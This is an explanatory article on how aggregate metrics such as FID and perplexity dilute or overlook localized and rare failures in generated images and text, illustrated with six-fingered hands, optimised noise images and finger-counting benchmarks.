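# Why aggregate quality metrics miss localized failures in model outputs

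## How a single quality score is computed, and what averaging removes

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce new images, text or other material. Developers cannot look at everything a model might produce, so to compare versions they usually generate thousands of outputs and compute one number over them. Such a number is an aggregate metric, which summarises the quality of many outputs or of many parts of one output. The most common one for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so a lower score is better. FID is also a distributional metric, meaning that it compares the two sets as wholes and does not score individual images.

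Suppose a model generates 50,000 portraits and the set has a low FID. In one of them, a woman waves at the camera. The skin, light and background would pass for a photograph, but her raised hand has six fingers. A viewer would notice the hand almost at once, yet the set's FID would be practically the same if the hand were normal. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) mentions six fingers as a typical anomaly in generated images that are otherwise good enough.

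The sixth finger is a local failure, an error confined to a small part of an otherwise good output. In this set it is also a rare failure, an error found in only a small share of outputs. The two properties are independent. If a model smudges the eyes in every face it draws, the failure is local but common. A frame of static returned once in ten thousand runs is rare but fills the whole image. FID averages over both the area within each output and the outputs in the set.

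### From pixels to one number

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID as a side product of work on training image generators.

1. Run every image, real and generated, through Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection.
2. Stop near the end of the network, where it holds 2,048 small maps of the image. Each map is a grid of 8 by 8 positions, and the value at a position reflects how strongly some learned pattern appears around there. Average each map over its 64 positions. The layer table in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) shows this pooling step. It leaves 2,048 numbers per image, and each of them is a feature: one of the numbers by which a trained network describes an image or text.
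3. For each set, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, a table of 2,048 rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other cells hold how pairs of features vary together.
4. Put the means (m₁ for the real set, m₂ for the generated one) and the covariance matrices (S₁ and S₂) into the formula:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^(1/2))

The part before the plus sign is the squared distance between the two lists of means. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and this term grows as the two sets differ more in how widely their features spread and how they vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. FID would be zero if the means and covariances matched exactly, but *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows that in practice even two sets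 of real photographs score above zero, by an amount that depends on how many images each set holds.

The score loses detail about an image in two averaging steps. Averaging over positions discards where in the image something happened, so an extra 10 at one position and an extra 0.156 at all 64 give the same feature value. Averaging over images then discards which image it happened in. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) wanted to see which parts of a single picture matter to FID, but the metric has no value for a single image. They therefore computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images in advance and added the picture of interest as the 50,000th. The new mean is 49,999/50,000 of the old mean plus 1/50,000 of the new picture's features, so any effect of a bad hand on those features is divided by 50,000 in the mean.

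Replacing Inception-v3 with a newer network does not by itself solve the problem. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, note that most image encoders also average over positions, and that the FID variants built on the networks CLIP and DINO have the same weakness. Some metrics keep part of the layout. Spatial FID, described in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), adds features from an earlier layer, before the pooling, but it still averages over images.

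### A worked example with one feature

In a toy example, one feature's average over positions has a variance of 0.1 in the real set, or a standard deviation of about 0.316. The generator reproduces this feature perfectly except for one defect, which raises the feature by 10 at one of the 64 positions. The defect appears in 10% of images, regardless of what else they show.

In an affected image, averaging over positions reduces the 10 to 10/64, or about 0.156. That is half a standard deviation, well within the ordinary variation among good images. Averaging over images multiplies it by 0.1, so the mean of the generated set moves by about 0.016. Squaring that shift gives 0.00024. The variance also rises from 0.1 to about 0.1022 because only a tenth of the images have the defect, and this adds 0.00001. The total contribution to FID is about 0.00026.

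For comparison, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 5.30 for StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator. The share contributed by a defect in one image out of ten is therefore about twenty thousand times smaller than a good model's whole score.

The example illustrates the loss but does not estimate it for real images. Each value in the grid depends on a wide patch of the picture, and these patches overlap, so a sixth finger would change several values. It would also change more than one feature, and the result is quite sensitive to how many. If ten uncorrelated features changed in the same way in the same images, the contribution would be about 0.0035, but if all 2,048 did, it would be about 3.8, which would be easy to notice.

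That sensitivity helps explain why FID earned its reputation. Heusel and colleagues tested it on photographs of faces by adding noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl and scattered black and white pixels, and by mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in every case. But the damage was severe. The mildest rectangle test put five rectangles on an image, each scaled to a quarter of the image's size, and the mildest contamination replaced a quarter of the set. These tests are good evidence that FID tracks heavy or widespread damage, but they provide very little evidence about whether it detects a flaw the size of a finger or one bad picture in a thousand.

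### The same two steps in text

Text metrics average over tokens (words or pieces of words) or sentences within a document, and then over documents or prompts. Perplexity, the oldest of these metrics in common use, measures how badly a model predicts existing text. At each position in the text, one takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) averages these values within each document and then across documents. Strictly, this average is the log-perplexity, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity.

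Suppose a model should give the correct digit in a date a probability of 0.9 but gives it only 0.001. The loss on that token rises by 6.8. The average loss over a thousand-token document rises by 0.0068, and if one document in ten contains such an error, the average over all documents rises by 0.0007. Perplexity scores predictions, but averaging can also hide errors in scores for finished answers. If a grader marks each sentence right or wrong, a twenty-sentence answer with one false sentence gets 95%. If a tenth of the model's answers have one false sentence and the rest have none, its overall score is 99.5%.

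*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that this effect can be extreme for perplexity. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. For a wide class of models built on the Transformer, the usual language model architecture, the paper shows that if a model copies arbitrarily long stretches of some string correctly and with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though their log-perplexity approaches zero as they get longer. A wrong digit adds only a bounded amount to the total, and the average divides that amount by an ever larger length. The experiments compared a string of all zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the chance of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed, while the log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. This happened in a small model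 trained for the task and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

The researchers blame averaging for only part of the problem. Perplexity also mixes correctness with confidence, so a less accurate model can get the better score if its confidence better matches its accuracy. Shorter texts would not fix this second problem.

### Dilution, feature blindness and coverage gaps

A failure can escape an aggregate metric in more than one way, and the remedy depends on which.

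Dilution means that the metric measures the failure, but averaging makes its effect too small to notice, as with the defect worth 0.00026 in the toy example.

Feature blindness means that the features a metric uses do not register the failure. For example, Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, blurred one region at a time in real photographs of faces and measured the Fréchet distance between the originals and the blurred copies. With Inception features, heavy blur over the eyes barely changed the distance. Averaging over images cannot explain this, since every copy in the set had the blur. The small area of the eyes probably doesn't explain it either, since the same blur had a clearer effect on the distance with features from networks trained on faces.

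The likely cause is what Inception-v3 learned from ImageNet, which has no category for a person or a face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures can be "blind to any image features that fail to help with this goal". When they mapped which regions of generated portraits affected FID most, they found mostly areas outside the face, around things such as seat belts and bow ties. Adding more images doesn't fix this, because a feature that has the same value with and without the defect also has the same average.

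A coverage gap means that no test input triggers the failure, or that no test checks for it. A developer who tests an image model only with prompts for landscapes will never see how it renders hands. Even an excellent metric with sensitive features will miss a failure that isn't in the sample.

These explanations can overlap. The blurred eyes that Kabra and Balakrishnan describe are mainly a case of feature blindness, but if a few features reacted faintly, dilution would weaken that reaction too. One cannot tell the two apart from the final score alone.

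### What the single number is for

Aggregate metrics exist because developers compare models repeatedly. Heusel and colleagues computed FID after every 1,000 training updates of one generator, using 50,000 new images each time. A run of 225,000 updates therefore required 225 evaluations and more than eleven million images, too many for a panel of people to review, and they repeated each run eight times. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of image generators, calls automated metrics an essential, reproducible baseline where large human studies are impractical, but acknowledges that many researchers use FID without examining its limits. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of work on disguising faces in photographs, found that FID was among the most reported metrics, while studies with human viewers were rarely used because of their cost and scale.

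For text models, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity in November 2026 as a common yardstick for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out data from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from those figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Seeing such a trend requires a fixed, repeatable number, but that number does not guarantee the quality of any particular answer.

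Researchers make that mistake with FID fairly often. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) observe that developers accept a faster way of generating images once it matches or lowers FID, assuming that quality has survived. They split the score into parts that add up exactly to the total. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures compared with a collection of everyday photographs, 24% of the FID lay along one direction in feature space, which runs roughly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. Using more refinement steps per picture improved the average rating from a model that scores images one by one but worsened FID, and two thirds of the increase in FID lay along that same direction. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that such reversals depend on which real photographs serve as the reference.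 A difference in FID between two models may therefore reflect how busy the pictures are more than whether anything in them is wrong.

Some researchers print sample images next to the score for this reason. *One-Sided Quantile Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) does so, remarking that FID summarises "distribution match but not per-sample fidelity or failure modes". The samples help a little, but readers have to spot the faults themselves, and a rare failure will probably not appear in the samples printed.

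More systematic alternatives include human rating, targeted probes and per-instance checks. In human rating, people either give the whole output one score or mark its faulty parts. A targeted probe is a test designed to bring out or detect one specific kind of failure, such as a wrong number of fingers. A per-instance check automatically evaluates each output, or each claim or part of it.

In *Detecting GAN Generated Errors*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2019) built an early method for checking individual images because, they wrote, FID is adequate for a large set but cannot evaluate a single image. They pasted patches of generated images into real ones, so they knew the origin of every pixel, and trained a network to tell the two apart. Given a new image, the network produces a map of suspected errors. To rank images, Zhu and colleagues averaged each map over all its pixels to get a single score.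 This averaging can again hide a small fault, though the map still shows where to look.

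## Visual noise that scores better than real photographs

FID can miss failures much larger than a sixth finger. In *What FID Hides*, Chen made a set of 512 unrecognisable images of visual noise that got a better FID than a set of real photographs.

Chen made these images without a generative model, by starting with random noise at 64 by 64 pixels and using an optimiser to adjust the pixels while Inception-v3 stayed fixed. The only objective was to bring the mean and covariance of the set's features close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs, so nothing rewarded an image for looking like an object. The finished set had an FID of 24.7, while 512 other ImageNet photographs, not used in the optimisation, scored 58.6 against the same reference. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the noise scored 31.1 and the real images 76.0.

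### Why matching means and covariances is not enough

Chen's Proposition 1 covers any score that depends only on means and covariances and equals zero when they match. If the real features vary and have finite variances, a different distribution exists with the same mean and covariance, so the score between the two is zero.

The proof constructs such a distribution. If the real features do not follow a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), it uses the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. If they do, it replaces the bell curve along each main axis with two equally likely values, one standard deviation above the mean and one standard deviation below.

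Very different distributions of a single feature can have the same mean and variance. A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 shares both with a feature that is −1 in half of the images and 1 in the other half, and with a feature that is 0 in 98% of images, 7.07 in 1% and −7.07 in 1%. FID between any two of these distributions would be zero, even though 2% of images in the last one lie about seven standard deviations from the mean.

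The proposition concerns features and does not by itself guarantee that any image has those features. The optimised noise shows that images can at least come close. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), the most common alternative to FID, also failed to detect the noise. KID compares images in pairs using a similarity function called a kernel, in this case a polynomial of degree three, so it also responds to third moments, such as how lopsided a distribution is. Its estimate was practically zero for both the noise and the held-out photographs.

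### Why the real photographs scored so badly

Two large samples of photographs from the same collection should have an FID near zero. But a covariance matrix for 2,048 features contains about 2.1 million distinct values, and 512 images can vary in at most 511 independent directions. Two small samples therefore give quite different matrices by chance, which raises the FID. For real CIFAR-10 photographs, Chen measured an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. On ImageNet, Yang, Geng and colleagues obtained 1.68 when they compared 50,000 validation photographs with the training set in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026).

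The small sample also explains how noise could score better than photographs rather than just match them. The optimiser fitted random quirks of one reference set, which the held-out photographs did not share. More data would remove most of that advantage, but the metric would still miss differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. Chen also built artificial feature sets that form two clusters but have the same underlying mean and covariance as the CIFAR-10 features. They scored 24.5 at the smaller sample size and 2.00 at the larger, almost the same as real photographs at both sizes.

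### Adding a test and a direction

Chen's own method, ZID, starts from the same Inception features. It pools the real and generated images, measures how similar they are to one another, and adds up the similarities within each set. It then compares the two totals with those expected if the labels "real" and "generated" were assigned at random. The weighted sum of the totals responds mainly to a shift in the whole generated set, and their difference responds mainly to a change in its spread. ZID does this with three measures of similarity, one of which is sensitive to very close pairs, and combines the resulting six numbers so that one large value is enough to raise the score.

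ZID tests whether a score could be due to chance by shuffling the labels 499 times and recomputing everything each time. The held-out photographs scored 0.86, and about a third of the shuffles scored at least that high. The noise scored 17.2, which no shuffle reached. Chen treats the noise result as descriptive because the optimiser had used the reference set to make the images, which breaks an assumption of the test.

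ZID separated the noise from photographs using Inception features, so feature blindness cannot explain FID's failure here. FID lost the difference when it reduced those features to means and covariances, which is the most extreme form of dilution.

The direction comes from the sign of the difference between the two totals and indicates whether the generated images are too much alike or too scattered. FID has no such sign. Chen varied the guidance of DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet generator. Stronger guidance makes the generator follow the requested category more strictly. For one category, the weakest guidance gave an FID of 40.9 and the strongest gave 38.4, so the two settings look about equally good. But the images made with the weakest guidance covered 80% of the variety in the real photographs, while those made with the strongest covered only 6.5%. ZID labelled the first set too scattered and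 the second too uniform. It gave no direction for the optimised noise because two of its similarity measures disagreed.

The test's yes-or-no result is less useful to a developer. It rejected equality at every guidance setting of DiT-XL/2, and hardly anyone would have expected the generated images to match real ones perfectly.

### From a constructed failure to ordinary use

Chen's images were made specifically to defeat the metric. They prove that a set of worthless images can get a good FID, but not how often this happens with a generator trained for another purpose. There is no reason to think that such a generator would start producing pure noise with matching statistics.

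Developers do optimise for FID, and Yang and colleagues did so openly by using it as a training objective. One of their generators reached 0.72, less than half the score of the real validation photographs. Yet when they trained the same base model using features from different networks, the version with the lowest FID did not produce the best images, and some versions with much higher FIDs produced objects with better structure. In a stress test, they optimised Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The resulting images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, but their FID was 2.09, better than the model's 3.31 before this training.

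Several recent generators have a lower FID than real photographs, which score 1.68, even though they were not trained to optimize FID. Yang and colleagues asked 17 people to compare grids of nine images, and collected 2,929 votes across this and a related comparison. The participants preferred real photographs to the strongest generator tested. The panel was small, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lower FID means more realistic pictures.

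Selecting among generated images can also lower FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated more images than they needed and kept a subset in which Inception-v3's ImageNet categories appeared about as often as in the real set. For portraits, these categories include bow ties and seat belts. FID fell considerably, although the images themselves had not improved.

The largest comparison with human judgement is in Stein, Cresswell and colleagues' *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023). They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, trained on four collections: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants viewed generated images and training photographs one at a time and judged whether each was real, giving 207,000 responses. A model's score was the share of images that people misjudged, so a higher score meant more convincing images.

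Stein and colleagues calculated 17 metrics for the same models. Outside CIFAR-10, they found no strong correlation between human error rates and any common metric computed with Inception features. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps, fooled people most often on three of the four collections and tied for first on faces. Yet generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type trained against a network that is itself trained to detect fakes, often had the better FID.

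FID also rewards variety, which the participants did not judge, but Stein and colleagues measured diversity separately and found that it did not account for the disagreement. GigaGAN, for instance, was further from the training photographs in diversity than most of the diffusion models, yet had a better FID. The study is good evidence about ranking models by realism. It offers less evidence about local failures, because the human error rate is itself an average over images and the participants did not mark what revealed an image as fake.

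### How large a difference has to be

A lower FID may also be luck. A number called a seed determines the random choices in training, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training images. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of one ImageNet generator, changing only the seed, and drew ten sets of images from each copy. Across the 250 evaluations, FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

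Most of this spread came from training. The standard deviation between copies was 0.44, which is 3.2 times the spread from drawing new images with the same copy. Researchers who report error bars usually measure only the spread from drawing new images, so their error bars are too narrow. Generating more images does not fix this, because it does not reduce the variation between training runs.

Across four model sizes and many stages of training, the standard deviation between runs stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the FID, with a median of 1.3%. Dufour and colleagues advise treating differences below about 2% as inconclusive, and elsewhere they ask for differences below 3% to 4% to be confirmed with several seeds. The stricter figure is easier to defend when comparing two single runs, because both runs vary. Their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, and two standard deviations are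 about 3.7%. Tuning the guidance separately for each seed and sample reduced the spread to 0.67% but changed which seeds came out best.

If the 1.3% also held for StyleGAN2, whose FID was 5.30, retraining alone would typically move the score by about 0.07, more than 250 times the effect of the toy defect from the previous section (about 0.00026). Even the version of the defect that changed ten features would be about 20 times too small to stand out. But the measurements cover only one family of generators on ImageNet, and Dufour and colleagues do not claim that the 1.3% applies universally.

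### What the proposed repairs fix

Most proposals replace the features, the distance or the unit of comparison.

Better features help most with feature blindness. Stein and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance matched human judgments much better when they replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained on a large, varied set of images without category labels. Better features also help with video, where the standard version of FID barely changes when a video flickers. Lee and Kim distorted real clips with a blur that changed from frame to frame, then measured how much of the distance came from the main flicker direction. The share was 2% with the usual action-recognition features and 47% with features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained without action labels.

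Using features from a different network doesn't fix the problem of comparing only two moments, the mean and covariance. Chen sampled artificial features from a Gaussian fitted to real ones, and they scored better than held-out real data with both Inception and an earlier DINO network.

Jia and colleagues make the more basic objection that networks trained to recognise objects learn to ignore differences in texture, sharpness and local coherence that people notice, because they should give the same answer for a sharp dog and a slightly smeared one. They propose instead using a network trained to reconstruct images, which turns each picture into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. Their metric compares how often codes and neighbouring pairs of codes occur in the real and generated sets. They report that it agrees with human ratings more closely than earlier metrics do. The codes address what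 the recognition features ignore, but the metric still pools counts across all the images in a set, so a bad hand in one picture would change only a few counts among millions.

Yang and colleagues measure the generated set's distance with six networks, divide each distance by that of real validation photographs, and average the results, so real photographs score 1. The stress-test images with the good FID of 2.09 scored 50.66 on this scale. The measure clearly improves on FID, although the researchers believe that all six networks miss some visible imperfections.

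The other common approach is to change the distance. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) found cases in which heavier distortion improved FID, and proposed CMMD, which combines a Gaussian kernel with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Unlike the polynomial kernel in KID, a Gaussian kernel gives a distance of zero only if the two feature distributions are identical, so Proposition 1 would no longer apply with unlimited data. Jia and colleagues point out that with limited data, much depends on the kernel's width, which sets how close two images must be to count as similar.

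Chen's trials give some idea of the practical gain. Chen altered real image features in eight ways and checked how often each metric gave the worse score to the more heavily altered of two sets, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Metric | Average over eight kinds of change | Worst kind |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 66% | 27% |
| KID | 74% | 48% |
| Gaussian kernels of several widths | 88% | 57% |
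| ZID | 97% | 83% |

Those changes were designed to cover many kinds of difference, including several that don't alter the mean or covariance. Fréchet and kernel distances gave nearly the same ranking of the actual generators that Stein and colleagues studied when both used the same features. So for everyday comparisons, the choice of features probably matters more than the choice of distance.

Switching to KID or DINOv2 features does not remove the influence of the reference photographs. Lee and Pak ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with between 15 and 50 refinement steps and compared the results with six reference collections. More steps generally raised the images' automatic ratings. FID also improved on two collections of faces, but it got worse on ImageNet and two collections of everyday photographs. How tightly a collection's features cluster explained 71% of the variation in this trend between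 collections, though six collections are few for such an estimate. The trend still depended on the collection when they used KID or DINOv2 features. They recommend tightly clustered references such as faces, but these are of little use for evaluating images of other subjects.

Patch FID and spatial FID are meant to recover the location of a fault. Patch FID computes the distance on crops, so a hand fills more of each picture the network receives, and features can respond to a fault they missed at the smaller size. Cropping does little to counter dilution, however. If each image in the toy example becomes four crops, the defect raises the feature by 0.625 instead of 0.156 in an affected crop, but only 2.5% of crops have it instead of 10% of images, so the mean shifts by the same amount. The variance grows more. If the ordinary variation stays the same, this raises the contribution to FID from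 about 0.00026 to 0.00046, which is still tiny.

Stein and colleagues included spatial FID in their study and found that the alternatives to FID differed from human judgments much as FID did.

### What a perfect test would leave open

A test that could always tell whether two distributions were the same would catch Chen's noise and every other trick of that kind, but it would still give one answer for the whole set. *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for evaluating generated medical images, finds that FID, KID and similar metrics lack scores for individual images, and better statistics would not add them.

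A generated set can differ from the real one even when no single image is faulty. For example, the real set might be half cats and half dogs, while the generator draws 60% cats and 40% dogs, all of them flawless. A perfect test would correctly detect a difference, but only in the proportions.

Some tests do compute a number for each image as an intermediate step. One kind trains a classifier to tell real images from generated ones and uses its accuracy as the measure of difference. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible classifier would give every cat in this example, including the real ones, a 55% chance of being generated. That number reflects how over-represented a kind of image is among the generated ones. A six-fingered hand would get a high value if the real photographs contained nothing like it, but so would a flawless picture in a style they lacked. And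 if one real photograph in twenty has a blurred face, a generator that blurs faces equally often would still pass the test.

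## Hands with the wrong number of fingers

The most direct way to find out how often a model draws six-fingered hands is to generate a few thousand hands and count the fingers. CountHalluSet, a test suite from October 2025, automates this for diffusion models, checking images for the wrong number of objects or fingers. The study also computed FID for the same images and found that, for hands, a better score often did not mean fewer wrong counts.

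A diffusion model removes noise in steps, using a network trained on real images with added noise to predict which part of a noisy image is noise. The standard procedure starts from pure noise and takes 1,000 steps. Faster methods, called solvers, take far fewer, larger steps, and the developer can choose how many after training. A first-order solver follows one prediction in a straight line for the whole step, while a second-order solver runs the network again within the step to correct for the path's curvature.

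### How the finger counter works

CountHalluSet has three collections of training images. ToyShape contains 30,000 simple pictures of triangles, squares and pentagons, and SimObject contains 30,000 computer-rendered scenes with mugs, apples and clocks. Every picture in these two has one to three objects. RealHand consists of 5,050 photographs of hands against plain backgrounds such as walls and blackboards, all with five visible fingers. The researchers trained a separate model on each collection, so they knew which counts appeared in each model's training data.

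Evaluating hands takes an extra stage because a generated hand can be blurred, cracked or so deformed that it has no definite number of fingers. A classifier trained on 2,500 labelled images first sets these hands aside as other visible failures. A detector trained on 2,000 images with marked fingertips then counts the fingers in the rest. Three people checked 500 random images and found the classifier more than 96% accurate and the detector more than 99% accurate.

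However, the counter checks only the total number of digits. It passes a five-digit hand with two thumbs, or one with five middle fingers and no thumb. The measured error rates therefore miss some malformed hands.

### A better FID without better hands

For each setting, the researchers generated as many hands as there were training photographs and averaged the results over three seeds. The last column below shows the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers, among those clear enough to count.

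| Solver and steps | FID | Other visible failures | Wrong counts, all images | Wrong counts, countable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 25 | 29.86 | 18.06% | 12.95% | 15.8% |
| First-order, 100 | 25.21 | 10.63% | 14.55% | 16.3% |
| Second-order, 50 | 23.42 | 7.22% | 15.99% | 17.2% |

With the first-order solver, increasing the number of steps from 25 to 100 improved FID by about 16%, far more than FID normally varies between seeds. Other visible failures fell by two fifths, but the share of images with wrong finger counts rose from 12.95% to 14.55%.

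Much of that rise comes from how the images are categorized. A hand that would have been a smear at 25 steps may have six clear fingers at 100, which moves it from one kind of failure to the other. Among countable hands, the error rate rose by only half a percentage point. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, and the classifier's errors could also affect it. The safer conclusion is that FID improved considerably but the fingers did not.

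The second-order solver gives stronger evidence of a reversal. At 50 steps, it had the best FID of the six fast settings the researchers tried, but also the highest rate of wrong counts by either measure. Its error rate among countable hands was 1.4 points higher than that of the first-order solver at 25 steps, a gap too large to explain by sampling chance alone.

The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image generator, on the same photographs. More than 99% of its hands were clear enough to count, so the sorting problem nearly disappears. Going from 25 to 100 steps with the first-order solver improved FID from 61.51 to 57.70, but wrong finger counts rose from 33.6% to 36.3%. With the second-order solver, the same increase improved FID from 58.53 to 56.69 and left wrong counts near 34%.

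In a further test, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without fine-tuning, ten prompts for a single hand with all its fingers in view. They could not inspect the model's training data, and ordinary photographs often hide a finger, so they counted only hands with six or more fingers as wrong. The model still drew hands with six and seven fingers. Counting only extra fingers ignores every missing one, so it gives a minimum error rate, but it makes the test usable on models with secret training data.

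Open hands may be too easy a test for the newest commercial image generators. According to *Benchmark*, published by the design software company IMG.LY, the leading models rarely fail on simple hands. It therefore tests a hand holding a sphere, which combines a grip, partly hidden fingers and a reflection. Every model gets the same prompt and fixed seeds, and the score is the share of failed pictures, because occasional failures rule a model out for advertising. A developer who tested only open hands would miss any failures specific to harder images.

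### What FID did track

The CountHalluSet paper reports the correlation between each failure rate and FID across the sampling settings. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise together, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises. Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line describes the relationship, while Spearman's uses only the rankings.

| Failure rate compared with FID | Pearson, fast solvers | Spearman, fast solvers | Pearson, with 1,000-step sampler | Spearman, with 1,000-step sampler |
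|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong counts, rendered objects | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Wrong counts, hands | −0.91 | −0.83 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| Other visible failures, hands | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| All failures, hands | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

FID did well on blurred, cracked and badly deformed hands, where every coefficient was at least 0.94. It also ranked the settings perfectly by total failure rate, so a developer could have relied on it to find the setting that produced the fewest ruined pictures.

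But the total contains little information about finger counts. Across the six fast settings, other visible failures ranged from 7.2% to 18.1% of images, while wrong finger counts ranged only from 13.0% to 16.0%. The total therefore rose and fell mostly with the other failures, and a metric could track it closely without measuring finger counts.

The strong negative correlation for hands is also fragile, because it comes from six settings of one model and disappears when the 1,000-step sampler is added. That sampler had the fewest wrong finger counts (10.75%) and the fewest other failures (2.39%), and it also ranked first by FID. FID was misleading only for choosing among the faster solvers, which developers use because 1,000 steps take so long.

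On the rendered objects, more steps reduced both wrong counts and FID. One plausible reason FID reflected these errors but not the finger errors is that an extra mug changes a large part of a simple scene, whereas a well-drawn sixth finger only adds a little more of a texture that is already there. Rarity cannot be the main reason FID missed the finger errors, since about one generated hand in seven had a wrong count. The remaining explanations are dilution within the image and feature blindness, which these experiments cannot separate.

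### Fewer wrong hands and a worse FID

The researchers also tried to reduce the errors by changing the training. They used a segmentation network, which finds the outline of an object, to make a mask of each hand. They then trained a new version of the model to generate the photograph and its mask together, so that the mask would keep the shape of the fingers plausible.

With the second-order solver at 50 steps, wrong finger counts fell from 15.99% to 9.66%, but FID worsened from 23.42 to 32.07. Other visible failures also fell, for example from 9.33% to 3.51% at 25 steps. More hands were therefore countable and fewer of them were wrong, so the way hands were sorted does not explain the improvement.

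This result also limits what one can infer from the high correlations above, which describe one model under different sampling settings. When the model changed, FID got worse even though both kinds of failure became less common. Some of the increase in FID may reflect a real loss, since FID also responds to variety, colour and background, which neither failure rate covers. The new version was trained for 120,000 steps and the old one for 80,000, so the masks may not be the only reason the hands improved.

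The method worked less well on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 25 first-order steps, it cut wrong finger counts from 33.6% to 28.4%, but other visible failures rose from 0.6% to 9.5%. FID worsened from 61.51 to 70.65, here correctly reflecting a decline in overall picture quality. At 100 steps, the masks increased wrong finger counts as well.

### Images from the gaps between examples

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) proposed that diffusion models produce extra fingers through mode interpolation. A mode is a cluster of similar examples in the training data, and a model interpolates when it generates something from the empty space between two neighbouring clusters.

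They first showed this with single numbers instead of images. The training data formed three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a value such as 1.5 was practically impossible. They trained a model on 50,000 of these numbers and used it to generate 100 million new ones, some of which fell in the gaps between the curves.

At every point and noise level, the network estimates the direction in which the data become more probable. Near the midpoint between two clusters, the correct direction flips abruptly from one cluster to the other. The network learned a smooth transition instead, so the pull towards either cluster was too weak around the middle and some samples got stuck there. The error became less common with more training data, wider gaps between clusters and more sampling steps. In a grid of 25 clusters, it occurred only between nearest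 neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands and found extra and missing fingers among its outputs. Their argument is weak where it moves from numbers to hands. The gaps between three bell curves are easy to see, but it is much harder to show that a six-fingered hand lies between two particular clusters of real hands. The CountHalluSet results only partly fit the theory. More steps reduced wrong counts for shapes, as predicted, and the 1,000-step sampler made the fewest errors on hands, but going from 25 to 100 steps did not help with hands.

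The theory led to a check that can be run on each image. At each step of generation, the model has a current estimate of the finished picture. This estimate settles towards the end for a normal sample but keeps changing for a sample in a gap. The check measures the variance of the estimates over a window of steps and rejects images with a high value. On their artificial datasets, Aithal and colleagues could remove more than 95% of the impossible samples and keep 96% of the valid ones.

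### A spurious way for an image to vary

A newer explanation uses local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways an image can change and still look plausible to the model. Most small changes to the pixels of a hand photograph just add noise, but a few, such as a slight bend in a finger or a dimmer light, give another plausible photograph. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) argue that this dimension is too high around malformed hands because the model treats the number of fingers as one more thing that can vary.

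Their detector estimates the dimension from the finished image:

1. Add a small amount of random noise, ε, to the image.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict that noise, giving ε̂.
3. Compute ‖ε − ε̂‖², the squared prediction error summed over all pixels, and average it over 32 random draws.

An ideal model can identify noise only where it makes the image implausible, so noise that turns one plausible image into another remains as error. The noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, so each direction in which the image can vary and stay plausible adds 1 to the average error. If there were exactly three such directions, the average error would be 3. This holds when the added noise is very small and the model's predictions are close to ideal.

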